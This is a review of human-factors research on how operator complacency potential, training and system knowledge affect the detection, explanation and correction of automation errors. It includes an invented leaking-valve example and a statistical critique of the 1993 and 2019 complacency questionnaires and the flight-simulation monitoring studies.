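# Complacency potential, training and knowledge: how the operator affects the handling of automation errors

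## What managing an automation error involves

Automation means having a machine or a program do work that a person would otherwise do, such as holding an aircraft at its altitude, keeping the flow through a pipe steady or suggesting a diagnosis to a doctor. It seldom removes the person altogether. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* (2022) quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that an operator in an automated system has two general kinds of task left: "to monitor" or "to take over". Monitoring can make taking over harder, because an operator who has only watched for hours can lose track of the state of the process and then has to step in when it is going wrong. People who supervise a system often become worse at detecting its errors and at taking over from it, which researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with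 machines, call the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

Some operators handle automation errors better than others, partly because of the system and the job and partly because of the operators themselves. Characteristics of the operator are called person variables. Three of them bear directly on automation errors: complacency potential (a lasting disposition to monitor automation too little), training, and knowledge of the system.

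### What counts as an automation error

An automation error occurs when an automated system misses something, raises a false alarm, gives a wrong diagnosis or recommendation, or takes a wrong action, whatever the internal cause. Engineers often make finer distinctions. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) defines a fault as anything that puts a system into a bad state, an error as the bad state itself, and a failure as the resulting departure from correct service. For example, poor lighting (a fault) may disrupt a robot's face recognition (an error), so that the robot greets the wrong person (a failure). What human factors researchers call an automation error is close to a failure in this sense. The operator sees the failure and has to work back to its cause. According to research that Honig and Oron-Gilad cite, even trained roboticists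 often cannot tell the cause of a failure from its symptoms.

A warning system can make two kinds of error, misses and false alarms, which *Type of automation failure* (2004), a thesis from the Georgia Institute of Technology, compares in automated decision aids. A miss is a failure to warn of a problem that is present, and a false alarm is a warning when there is no problem. A simple detector measures a quantity *x* and sounds an alarm when *x* exceeds a threshold *c*. Its miss rate is the probability that *x* stays at or below *c* when the problem is present, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that *x* exceeds *c* when the problem is absent. Lowering *c* reduces misses but adds false alarms, so a designer who cannot improve the measurement can only choose which error the operator will meet more often.

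Other errors come from systems that do more than warn. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) divides the work that automation can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, recommending a decision and executing an action. A sensor that drops a reading fails at the first stage, and a program that labels a harmless shadow on a scan as a tumour fails at the second. A route planner that sends a driver down a road its own map shows as flooded fails at the third, and an autopilot that descends when it should hold its altitude fails at the fourth. The stage affects whether the operator can stop an error before it takes effect. A driver can refuse a bad route, but a pilot can notice the descent only after the aircraft has started to lose altitude.

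Operator errors are distinct from automation errors, though the two can look the same to the operator. If someone presses the wrong button, the machine still does exactly what that button commands. Honig and Oron-Gilad classify such slips as interaction failures, separate from technical failures of hardware and software. They also note that people sometimes mistake intended but unexpected behaviour for a malfunction, so an operator may look for a fault in a system that is working correctly.

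### Three phases and four groups of variables

In a systematic review published online in 2013 and in print in 2014, McBride, Rogers and Fisk use the term error management for "detecting, understanding and correcting errors". Detection is noticing that an error has occurred. Explanation, which they call understanding, is working out what the error is and why it happened. Correction is restoring a safe state.

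People do not always go through the phases in that order. An operator may switch the automation off, run the process by hand and look for the cause afterwards, which is often sensible. Return-to-manual performance is how well the operator does the task by hand after the automation has failed. It is part of the correction phase, and a person can be good at it without ever finding out what went wrong. Conversely, an engineer may see at once why a controller has failed but be unable to do its job. Performance in one phase is therefore a poor measure of performance in the other two.

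Honig and Oron-Gilad's model of how people handle robot failures similarly has one part on perceiving and comprehending a failure and another on solving it, but it starts a step earlier, with how the robot communicates the failure. This step matters because the operator has much less detecting to do when a system reports its own breakdown, whereas a miss by definition comes with no alert.

Airline training uses "error management" in another sense. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, has a scheme for managing crew members' own errors through avoidance, detection and response. Avoidance is included because a crew can prevent some of its own errors, whereas an operator can seldom prevent an automated system from erring. Both senses include detection. The ATSB lists monitoring and cross-checking as aids to detection, along with an attitude of expecting errors, which is close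 to the opposite of complacency.

McBride and colleagues sort the variables that contribute to error management into four groups:

- **Automation variables** are properties of the system. Reliability is one: how often the system gets things right.
- **Person variables** are properties of the operator, such as complacency potential.
- **Task variables** are properties of the job, for instance how much time and trouble it costs to check what the system reports.
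- **Emergent variables** arise only when a particular person works with a particular system on a particular task. Workload is an example, since the same panel of alarms may swamp a novice and leave a veteran with time to spare.

The person group and the emergent group are the easiest to confuse, because everyday language often attributes things that depend on the situation, especially complacency, to the operator's character.

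### Complacency, trust and automation bias

Complacency is the behaviour of monitoring or checking automation less than a stated standard requires. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) reports no consensus on an exact definition, but offers a working one based on features common to accident analyses and laboratory studies. In that definition, a person monitors an automated system less often than would be best, and overall performance visibly suffers as a result.

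The last of those features invites an objection. If an investigator infers complacency from a missed error and then uses complacency to explain the miss, the explanation is circular. The survey notes that some researchers make a similar criticism, classing complacency, along with trust and mental workload, as a "folk" model with little scientific basis. Setting a standard in advance partly answers the objection. If the rules require operators to look at a gauge every 15 minutes, an observer can count the looks whether or not anything goes wrong. By that standard, an operator who never looks is complacent even on a day when nothing fails, while one who looks on schedule but misses a fault that came and went within five minutes is not. People can still disagree about who should set the standard and whether it is a good one, but they can use evidence to argue about it.

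Complacency potential is a disposition, measured by questionnaire, that is supposed to last and to hold across many situations. Complacency itself comes and goes. In one model in the survey, it changes as the operator interacts with the automation, and it shifts the operator's attention, which may or may not lead to an error. Somebody with a high potential might therefore monitor properly for a whole shift because the shift was quiet or a supervisor was standing by, while somebody with a low potential might stop looking when three telephones ring at once.

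Trust is an attitude, the operator's view of how far a system can be relied on. It differs from reliance, which is what the operator does. Operators may distrust a controller and leave it unchecked anyway for want of time, or trust it completely and check it because the procedure demands it. Trust also attaches to a given system and moves with experience of that system, so it fits the emergent group better than the person group. (A general readiness to trust machines would be a person variable, and a near neighbour of complacency potential.)

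Automation bias is relying on an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The term applies to decision making, while complacency refers to monitoring. When the aid is imperfect, automation bias leads to two kinds of operator error. An omission error is failing to act on a problem because the system missed it and did not announce it. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, such as one based on a false alarm or wrong diagnosis. The safeguard against both is verification, which means checking the aid's output against independent information before accepting it.

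Complacency and automation bias are hard to distinguish in practice. An operator who misses a problem because no alarm sounded may not have been looking at all, or may have looked and taken the silence as proof that nothing was wrong. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that they are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. In their account, both result from interactions among personal, situational and automation-related characteristics. If that is right, complacency potential is only one of the factors that contribute to complacent behaviour, and a questionnaire score for it is unlikely to predict that behaviour very closely by itself.

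### Training and knowledge

Training is the instruction and practice given to the operator. System knowledge is what the operator knows about how the automation works, how reliable it is and when it fails. An employer can look up an operator's training in a record, but someone has to ask the operator to find out what they know.

Training and knowledge don't always go together. Operators forget what they learned in courses, and they learn things at the console, or from the technician who comes to fix it, that no course covered. Training also gives operators more than knowledge, such as a habit of glancing at a second gauge, skill with the manual controls, and a certain wariness. If trained operators catch more errors than untrained ones, the training worked, but researchers can't tell from that result alone whether the trained operators knew more or were simply more suspicious. To credit knowledge,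 researchers have to measure it separately.

A single percentage can mislead operators about an automated system's reliability. Suppose a leak alarm catches 99 percent of leaks and sounds falsely in 1 percent of the hours without a leak, and that leaks occur in one hour in a thousand. In a thousand hours the alarm will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who has heard only that the alarm is "99 percent accurate" may well decide after a week or two that it is broken, while one who also knows how rare leaks are will expect the false alarms and keep checking.

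### A leaking valve

In this invented example, a pump sends water through a pipe to a storage tank. A controller reads a flow meter just after the pump and adjusts the pump's speed to hold the flow at 100 litres a minute. It is also meant to raise an alarm if the supply to the tank falls short. A valve between the meter and the tank starts to leak 15 litres a minute, so the tank receives only 85. The meter still reads 100 because the water passes it before reaching the leak. The controller reports normal flow and raises no alarm, so the automation error is a miss. The control room has a separate gauge for the tank's level, which the controller does not use. Under the site's rules, the operator must compare that level with the reported flow every 15 minutes. The operator also has a day's deliveries to schedule.

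The operator can detect the error at the first check by comparing the tank's gain of 1,275 litres with the expected 1,500. If the operator waits an hour to check, 900 litres are lost first. Complacency potential could affect whether the operator checks at all. Of two equally busy operators, the one with the higher potential would be more likely to stay with the deliveries. Training could also affect this, for example if an instructor had once staged a silent leak and let the operator miss it. Knowledge could affect where the operator looks. An operator who knows that the meter sits upstream of the valve also knows that "normal flow" is no evidence about the last stretch of pipe. An operator who doesn't know this may faithfully reread the flow display every 15 minutes and still miss the loss.

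**Explanation.** Several causes fit the gap. The valve or the pipe may be leaking, the level gauge may be wrong, or the flow meter may read about 18 percent too high. The operator can test the gauge by dipping a measuring stick into the tank. To tell a leak from a bad meter, the operator can put the pump under manual control, slow it down and briefly close the inlet to the tank. If the meter still shows water moving, the water is escaping somewhere beyond the meter. Knowledge probably matters most here, because an operator who didn't know the layout of the pipe wouldn't think of this test. Training could teach the test as a drill, which would work for any fault the instructor foresaw. An operator with high complacency potential might stop early, accept the controller's report and blame the gauge. If the controller also displayed the message "level gauge fault" and the operator replaced a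 sound gauge without first dipping the tank to verify the message, that would be a commission error.

**Correction.** The operator now has to shut off the leaking valve and send the water round it through a bypass pipe. If the operator starts by closing the pipe on the tank side of the leak while the controller is still running, the measured flow drops, the controller speeds up the pump to bring it back to 100, and more water pours out of the valve. An operator who knows how the controller responds would switch it off first. Training would matter in the next few minutes, when the operator has to hold the flow steady by hand while opening the bypass. Someone who understands the controller perfectly but has never run the pump without it may do this badly. Complacency potential has little effect while the operator is controlling the flow by hand. It could matter again once the controller is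 back on, when somebody has to keep comparing the tank with the meter to be sure that the repair has held.

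## Questionnaires that measure complacency potential

An employer could identify the operators likely to skip the check on the tank by watching them for months and counting the checks they skipped. A questionnaire would be much cheaper, provided the answers reflected a lasting disposition to monitor too little. Researchers have produced two main questionnaires for this purpose, in 1993 and 2019. In both, people rate their agreement with a list of statements, called items, from 1 to 5.

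Factor analysis and Cronbach's alpha come up throughout the debate about these scales. Researchers use factor analysis to find groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, assuming that each group reflects one underlying attitude. Cronbach's alpha is the most common measure of reliability, which is the consistency of a score. It approaches 1 when the items in a group are strongly correlated, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

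### The 1993 scale

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, designed the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale to measure attitudes rather than behaviour. They thought overconfidence in automation might lead to complacent behaviour only when combined with conditions such as fatigue, heavy workload or unfamiliar equipment. They give the example of a pilot who skips some take-off checklist items for years without incident. The attitude has consequences only when something unchecked fails while the cockpit is busy.

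The questionnaire began as 100 statements drawn from pilots' incident reports, existing questionnaires on attitudes to computers, and discussions with engineers and psychologists. Four readers who knew the incident reports then picked the 20 that looked most like measures of complacency. One is "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller." Others concern CT scans, laser surgery, automatic landing systems and programming a video recorder. A few are scored in reverse. For example, drivers who say they worry about their cruise control when they pass a speed trap get a lower complacency score.

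Later accounts disagree about the number of items. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review for the research organisation MITRE, counts 20. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, count 16, but they found only 12 in print and could not obtain the other four. The original paper accounts for all three numbers. Four of the 20 statements were fillers to check that people were answering conscientiously, which leaves 16 scored items and a range of 16 to 80 points. Four of those 16 formed a factor that Singh and colleagues named General Automation and set apart from complacency, and their table lists only the remaining 12. Two of the missing four appear in the running text, including "I often use automated devices". The published statistics also fit a count of 16 scored items. The first factor has an eigenvalue of 3.05, meaning that it accounts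 for as much variation as 3.05 average items. Singh and colleagues put its share of the total at 19.1 percent, which is 3.05 divided by 16; with 20 items, the share would be about 15 percent.

The respondents were 139 undergraduates at the Catholic University of America, whose scores averaged about 58. Besides General Automation, Singh and colleagues found four factors, which they took to be components of complacency potential: confidence (four items, alpha 0.82), reliance (three items, 0.85), trust (three items, 0.89) and safety (two items, 0.95). They reported an alpha of 0.90 for the whole scale. Three months later, 44 of the students completed the scale again by post, and their two sets of scores correlated at 0.87. This correlation is the main evidence that the scale measures something lasting.

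Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. With 16 items and a first eigenvalue of 3.05, alpha cannot exceed (16/15) × (1 − 1/3.05), or about 0.72. If both published figures describe the same 16 items, at least one of them is wrong. The alpha of 0.95 for the two-item safety scale is also suspicious, because it requires a correlation of about 0.90 between an item about cash machines and an item about taping a television programme.

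The items may also not measure complacency at all. Several are close to questions of fact. Someone who knows that automatic landing systems have made flying safer will agree with the item that says so, and may still check the instruments every time. A high score could therefore reflect accurate knowledge as easily as a tendency to stop checking. Singh and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between their scale and a measure of attitudes to microcomputers, which they took as a sign that the scale measures something more specific than a liking for technology. They may be right, but the result doesn't show what the scale does measure. Gawron describes a NASA study of 40 undergraduates by Prinzel and colleagues (2001) in which scores correlated at 0.60 with proneness to boredom and at 0.71 with everyday lapses such as failing to notice road signs. These correlations are high for a questionnaire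 that barely mentions attention. With only 40 people, however, the second could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.84. Merritt and colleagues' much larger study did not include those two measures, and it gives little reason to think the scale measures attention.

### Testing the old scale again

Merritt and colleagues gave the 12 published items to 475 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well groups of items specified in advance reproduce the observed correlations. On one common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and 0.90 is a customary minimum, the four-factor model from 1993 scored 0.71 and a single-factor model scored 0.76. The four-factor model also produced negative error variances for two items. A real variance cannot be negative, so this is usually a sign that the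 model is wrong.

The subscales for reliance (0.39), trust (0.38) and safety (0.34) had very low reliabilities. Only the fourth, confidence, was passable, at 0.71. As alpha is usually interpreted, more than half of the variation in each weak subscale is noise, so findings based on the "trust" items alone deserve little weight.

Merritt and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure. The original sample was small for a factor analysis, with about seven people for each of the 20 statements. According to research they cite, such analyses recover the correct factors only 40 percent of the time with five people per item, and 60 percent with ten. Some of the technology, such as library card catalogues, was also no longer in everyday use by 2019, and the four missing items may have contributed.

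Many researchers have ignored the factors and added up all the items. The re-test partly supports this practice. The 12 items together had an alpha of 0.74, which is adequate for comparing groups and close to the ceiling of 0.72 implied by the 1993 eigenvalue. But the single-factor model fit poorly, which suggests that the total doesn't measure one thing, even though it is fairly consistent.

### The revised scale

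Merritt and colleagues also wrote a replacement, the AICP-R, mainly because the idea of complacency had changed since 1993. Researchers had come to see it as a shift of attention away from the automation and toward competing manual tasks, whereas the old items mostly concern how much people trust particular machines. The new scale has ten items, none of which names a device. Many mention being busy, because people with nothing else to do would probably all say that they would monitor the automation.

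The researchers split their sample at random, looked for factors in one half and tested the result in the other. They found two factors with five items each:

- **Alleviating Workload** covers the use of automation to save effort. One item is "Automation should be used to ease people's workload", and the others are about delegating tasks when busy and turning one's attention elsewhere. Its alpha was 0.84.
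- **Monitoring** covers whether automation needs watching. The items include "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time" and, scored in reverse, "I am likely to watch automation carefully for errors". Its alpha was 0.77.

This structure fitted the second half of the sample acceptably (0.92 on the same index) and far better than a single factor did. Scores on the two factors were surprisingly weakly correlated (0.14), and Merritt and colleagues advise treating them as separate scales. How much people want a machine to take over some of their work is evidently a poor predictor of whether they would monitor it. A total across all ten items is therefore difficult to interpret, since two people can reach the same total with opposite views on monitoring.

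### Propensity to trust and belief in perfect automation

Questionnaires also measure two traits closely related to complacency potential. *More Than a Feeling* (2021), a study of trust in a service robot, defines the first, propensity to trust automation, as how readily a person trusts automated systems in general. Merritt published a six-item measure of it in 2011, with items such as "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to". It has remained reliable. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) used a six-item scale of trust in machines with an alpha of 0.90, close to the 0.89 that Merritt and colleagues obtained in 2019. A newer instrument comes from *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024), which began with an online study of 669 people.

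The second related concept is the perfect automation schema, a tendency to see automation as infallible. Dzindolet and colleagues proposed it in 2002 to explain why some users lose so much trust after a machine makes an error. In *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (2015), Huber, Lee, Merritt and colleagues introduced a questionnaire with two parts. One measures "high expectations", the belief that automation performs extremely well, and the other measures "all-or-none thinking", the belief that a system that makes an error is broken. The two parts were only weakly related, and only all-or-none thinking was associated with a fall in trust after an automated aid made an error. All-or-none thinkers also showed less trust in *Trust in the Danger Zone* (2022), a study of people's trust in a robot's threat assessments.

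Merritt and colleagues gave their 475 respondents all of these questionnaires, along with a short one on liking to multitask. They also asked how often people would monitor automation in a set of imagined situations. The correlations were as follows:

| | 1993 scale (12 items) | Alleviating Workload | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust machines | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| High expectations | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
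| All-or-none thinking | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Preference for multitasking | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 1993 scale | – | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| How often they would monitor | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.38 |

The 1993 scale and Alleviating Workload behave similarly, and both overlap substantially with propensity to trust. Merritt and colleagues argue that the overlap is too small for either to be the same construct as propensity to trust. That is a fair reading of a correlation of 0.54, but unreliable measurement lowers correlations, and the standard correction raises the 1993 scale's to about 0.67. A study that finds an effect of "complacency potential" with the 1993 scale may well have found an effect of trusting machines in general. Monitoring is almost unrelated to the 1993 scale, so results obtained with one cannot be assumed to hold for the other, even though both are called complacency potential.

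All-or-none thinking is almost unrelated to any of the three. This makes sense if such thinking mostly affects what people do after noticing an error. An operator who thinks that way might monitor well but refuse to use the system again after a single false alarm.

The measure of the schema has also had problems. In 2019 its two parts had alphas of 0.69 and 0.64, and they correlated at 0.60 instead of being nearly separate. In 2023 Gibson, Capiola and colleagues published an updated version with acceptable reliability, but it was related to people's judgements of trustworthiness and their intentions to rely on a system only about as closely as the old version was.

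### What a high Monitoring score means

Merritt and colleagues contradict themselves about what a high score on the Monitoring scale means. They write in their results that people with higher scores "were less complacent", but in their discussion that higher scores went with "lower preferences to monitor", which would make those people more complacent.

The discussion is right that a high Monitoring score indicates a reluctance to monitor, despite the name. Three of the five items are statements against monitoring, so agreeing with them raises the score. The other two favour monitoring, and a note to the table of items marks them as recoded, so agreeing with them lowers the score. The item stating that one should pay attention to an automated aid's performance has a mean of 1.99 after recoding, which shows that most people agreed with it and received a low score for doing so.

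The confusion seems to come from the other measure's name. Merritt and colleagues call their imagined situations a scale of "hypothetical complacent behavior", but the answers run from 1 for "never" monitoring to 5 for "constantly", so a high score means the opposite of complacency. The correlation of −0.38 therefore means that people who think monitoring is a waste of time expect to do less of it. If a high score did mean complacency, the results would also imply that people who expect automation to be nearly perfect are less complacent than others, which is hard to believe.

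The size of the relationship also needs correcting. The abstract gives the correlation between Monitoring and hypothetical complacency as −0.42, but the correlation is −0.38, which corresponds to about 14 percent of the variation in the answers. In the tables, −0.42 is an unstandardised regression coefficient. It is the predicted change in stated monitoring, in points, for each extra point on the Monitoring scale when the 1993 scale and Alleviating Workload are held constant.

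The 1993 scale has also been scored in both directions. Singh and colleagues gave 5 points for strong agreement with a favourable statement, while Gawron describes the NASA study as using 1 for strong agreement. Anyone comparing results across studies first has to check which direction each study used.

### How good the validity evidence is

A scale is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. For complacency potential, the natural test is whether people with high scores monitor less. Singh and colleagues left that test to later research, and Merritt and colleagues only partly carried it out, because they asked people what they would do instead of observing them.

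Respondents imagined being very busy and then rated how often they would monitor automation such as a self-driving car they were riding in or the autopilot of "a passenger jet full of people". Few of them can have ever monitored an autopilot. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents mostly knew low-stakes automation such as car navigation, and that people often act differently when the risks are real.

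Asking people whether they are likely to watch automation carefully, and a few minutes later how often they would watch an autopilot, is close to asking the same question twice. Some agreement is expected because people like to be consistent, so 14 percent is modest. Still, Monitoring predicted the answers better than the trust scales did. The older scales, including the 1993 scale, together explained 6 percent of the variation. Adding the two new ones raised this to 16 percent, and all the improvement came from Monitoring. Monitoring therefore measures something that questions about trust do not, though it may be only people's opinion of their own diligence.

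The assumption that complacency potential holds across many situations is also untested, as Merritt and colleagues acknowledge. Their study offers slight evidence against it. They originally included five milder situations, involving things like a robot vacuum cleaner and a spell checker, but dropped them because the answers formed a separate factor and seemed to consist mostly of error. If people's answers about a spell checker do little to predict their answers about a passenger jet, a general disposition may not explain much of either. There is also little evidence that the disposition lasts. Merritt and colleagues surveyed their respondents only once, so that evidence still comes mainly from the 44 students who posted back their forms in 1993.

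### Since 2019

Between 2020 and 2026, no one appears to have published a translation of the revised scale, or a validation of it in a professional sample or against observed monitoring. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of human factors in cybersecurity, still names the 1993 and 2019 scales as the measures of complacency. Research on related traits has gone further in studying professionals. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), for instance, set out to test whether propensity to trust technology affects how dermatologists rely on an AI system's advice.

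Radley, at the University of Utah, tried to go back to concrete technology. *Automation-Related Complacency into the 21st Century*, an undated paper written after the 2019 scale appeared, contains Radley's objection that Merritt and colleagues' items are too abstract. People may have quite different machines in mind when they answer, and the scale would hide the difference. Radley updated the 1993 items, for example by replacing the card catalogue with a keyword search in an online article, and gave them to 99 psychology students. The objection is reasonable, but the study can't show that the updated scale is better. The new items were sorted into the four old subscales without a factor analysis, although those subscales had just failed in a much larger sample. Radley hypothesized that frequent users of a technology would score higher. Of 24 comparisons between heavy and light users, two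 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

The obvious next step would be to give the Monitoring items to people who supervise automation for a living and record what they look at. A single measure would not be enough, however. *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* (2026), a driving study with young men, found that changes in where the drivers looked, how well they perceived what was there and how quickly they responded were nearly unrelated, with no correlation stronger than 0.14. A questionnaire might therefore predict how often an operator glances at a gauge but not whether the operator notices a wrong reading.

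## Whether complacency potential predicts missed errors

A questionnaire score is useful to an employer only if people with high scores miss more automation errors. To test this, researchers need a task in which the automation errs often enough for them to count the misses, and most have used the same task.

### The 1993 multitask experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people run a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. The participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, used a version of this task in a later NASA experiment and describes how it works. The participant moves a joystick to keep a drifting circle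 on a cross, and switches pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks near 2,500 gallons. Another window shows four gauges. Sixteen faults occur every ten minutes, and each pushes the pointer of one gauge off centre. If the routine detects the fault, a red light comes on and the pointer returns to centre within four seconds. If the routine misses it, the green "OK" light stays on, and the participant has ten seconds to press the key for that gauge before the pointer resets itself.

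Parasuraman and colleagues varied how many of the 16 faults the routine caught. It always caught 14 (87.5 percent) for some participants and 9 (56.25 percent) for others, and for the rest it switched between these two rates every ten minutes.

According to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, participants whose automated routine alternated in reliability detected about 82 percent of the faults it missed, while those whose routine had constant reliability detected about 33 percent. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes, and only when participants had other tasks to do. When they had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly every fault, whatever the routine's reliability.

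People did about as badly with the poor constant routine as with the good one. The poor routine missed seven faults every ten minutes, which gave anyone watching good reason to distrust it. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that the consistency of the automation mattered more than its reliability. Prinzel explains this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which people form an impression of something when it doesn't seem to matter and then fail to reconsider that impression when it does. A routine that always behaves the same way gives them little reason to reconsider.

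Researchers have ruled out the gauges' position in a corner of the screen as the reason participants missed the faults. Prinzel summarises a 1997 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre. People with a constant routine still monitored them poorly.

Disposition can't explain the gap between 33 and 82 percent, because Parasuraman and colleagues assigned people to the routines at random. It could only explain why some people did better than others with the same routine. Even if it does, an employer might gain more by changing the automation or reducing the workload than by choosing different operators.

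### The correlation of −0.42

In *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, Singh and colleagues (1993) tested 24 non-pilots, who did the same three jobs and completed the 1993 complacency scale, a measure of extraversion and a checklist of how energetic they felt. Among participants with high complacency-potential scores, those with higher scores tended to detect fewer failures (the correlation between score and detection rate was −0.42). Extraversion made no difference. With the constant routine, energetic participants detected more failures than the others at the start.

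The main problem with the relationship, which Singh and colleagues call modest, is its uncertainty. With 24 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.40 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so −0.42 would just pass. But that correlation describes only the high scorers. If those were the top half of the sample, there were 12 of them, and the threshold for 12 people is 0.58. The 95 percent confidence interval would then run from −0.80 to +0.20, which includes a very strong relationship, no relationship, and a weak one in the opposite direction.

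Restricting the analysis to high scorers is defensible if complacency potential has no effect below some level. But a sample can be divided into many subgroups, and a correlation in one of them is weak evidence unless the researchers predicted it for that subgroup beforehand.

A study this small would also probably miss a real effect. Suppose the true correlation is 0.30 in size, which is respectable for a personality measure. Statisticians usually convert a correlation *r* to *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)], because *z* is nearly normally distributed with a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of people. A correlation of 0.30 becomes a *z* of 0.31. With 24 people the standard error is 0.22, so *z* must reach 1.96 × 0.22 = 0.43 to be significant, and the chance of that is only about 30 percent. An 80 percent chance, the customary target, requires *n* = 3 + [(1.96 + 0.84)/0.31]²,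 or about 85 people.

| People in the study | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.58 | 15% |
| 24 | 0.40 | 30% |
| 40 | 0.31 | 47% |
| 85 | 0.21 | 80% |

Small studies also overestimate the effects they do find. If the true correlation is 0.30, a study of 24 people will find a significant correlation only if it overestimates the true one by at least a third. A reader who sees only the significant results will therefore think the scale predicts missed errors better than it does.

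These calculations assume perfect measurement, so they overstate how well the studies could detect a correlation. When Merritt and colleagues re-tested the 12 published items of the 1993 scale, they got a reliability of 0.74. With a scale of that reliability, a true correlation of 0.30 would show up as about 0.26, and researchers would need about 116 people to detect it. Detection rates are also noisy, because the 87.5 percent routine misses only two faults every ten minutes, which leaves a participant 24 to find in four half-hour sessions. Someone who would catch half of these faults in the long run could score 30 or 70 percent on those 24.

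A correlation of 0.30 would be of limited use for choosing staff. If an employer rejected all applicants who scored in the top half for complacency potential, about four in ten of those rejected would have been better than average at detecting failures.

### Complacency potential, boredom and absent-mindedness

The best evidence for the scale comes from the NASA study of 40 undergraduates by Prinzel and colleagues (2001), in which scores correlated strongly with boredom proneness and everyday lapses of attention. The participants also did the three flight tasks, with either a constant or an alternating routine, and *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations* (Prinzel, 2002) reports their performance. The researchers split the students at the median into high and low complacency-potential groups and scored their monitoring with A′, a measure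 that combines detections and false alarms. The high group with the constant routine did significantly worse than the other three combinations of group and routine, which did about equally well (*F* = 11.49, *p* < 0.001).

We would expect this pattern if complacency potential were real. People inclined to stop checking did so when the automation was consistent, but monitored as well as anyone else when it kept changing.

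The other results fit the complacency explanation less well. The high group also tracked the target much worse than the low group, with an average error of 30.15 against 15.98, and rated its workload higher (57.05 against 46.67 on a standard scale). Tracking was manual, so if complacency means shifting attention from the automation to one's other work, complacent people should track at least as well as everyone else. Doing both tasks badly looks more like general difficulty in coping, or a lack of effort.

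Prinzel suggests that people prone to lapses of attention may run short of mental resources when they have several tasks, and rely on the automation because they are already struggling. On this view, complacency is partly a way of coping with overload. Prinzel cites an experiment by Grubb and colleagues (1994) that gives some support. Absent-minded participants did as well as others on a monitoring task but reported a higher workload, so they might have had less capacity left for a second task.

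Prinzel also argues that boredom contributes to complacency. Parasuraman and colleagues had denied this, reasoning that the two must be different because watching only the gauges must have been boring, yet their participants missed almost nothing. Prinzel replies that the researchers never measured boredom or workload, and that people often find monitoring tasks demanding. This reply weakens the 1993 argument but doesn't show that boredom makes people miss failures. To show that, researchers would have to make some participants more bored than others and compare their detection rates.

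Some of the study's figures are hard to reconcile. The average boredom score was 25.87 in the high group and 14.85 in the low group. The reported test of that difference (*F* = 67.31) implies a correlation of about 0.80 between group and boredom. But Gawron gives the correlation between the original scores as 0.60, and dividing people into two groups would normally lower it to about 0.48. An unusual distribution of scores might explain part of the discrepancy. The direction of scoring is also a concern. If low numbers meant agreement and nobody reversed them, the "high" group had the less favorable view of automation.

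Splitting at the median also wastes information. It treats a student just above the median as identical to the highest scorer and as the opposite of a student just below. For normally distributed scores, the split multiplies a correlation by about 0.80, so 0.30 becomes 0.24. This is roughly like discarding 36 percent of the participants. Splitting the 40 students into two groups gave about as much information as the full scores of 25 students would have. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30, researchers would need about 135 people with a median split, compared with 85 using full scores. The split also defines "high" relative to whoever took part, so a high scorer in one study might be a low scorer in another.

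*An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures* (DeVries, 2001), a master's thesis at Old Dominion University, looks at the same three traits and also concludes that some people are predisposed to automation-induced complacency. DeVries, the thesis director and another member of the thesis committee were all Prinzel's co-authors, so the thesis and the NASA study most likely describe a single experiment, and the thesis is probably not a separate confirmation.

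### Confidence as a rival predictor

In the self-efficacy experiment, Prinzel tested a different characteristic, people's confidence that they can do a particular task. The 30 participants had up to 110 hours of flying experience, and most were learning to fly. They first did a half-hour monitoring task and then rated how confident they were in their ability to do it. Prinzel split them at the median rating into a higher-confidence and a lower-confidence group. Both groups had done equally well on the task, so they differed in confidence but not in measured skill.

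A week later, the participants began the three flight tasks. Here A′ was the average of the detection rate and the rate of correctly not responding, so 0.5 was chance and 1 was perfect. The confident group averaged 0.89 and the unconfident group 0.74. With no false alarms, those scores would mean the groups detected 78 percent and 48 percent of the failures. Only unconfident people with the constant routine did significantly worse than the others.

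Confidence was also a disadvantage when the work became harder and participants could hand the tracking over to the automation. None of the confident participants did so, while 87 percent of the unconfident ones did. Prinzel reports that the unconfident group then monitored the gauges better than the confident group, presumably because it had less to do. The unconfident participants also rated the hard condition as less work than the easy one. Relying on automation for one task can evidently help a person catch automation errors in another.

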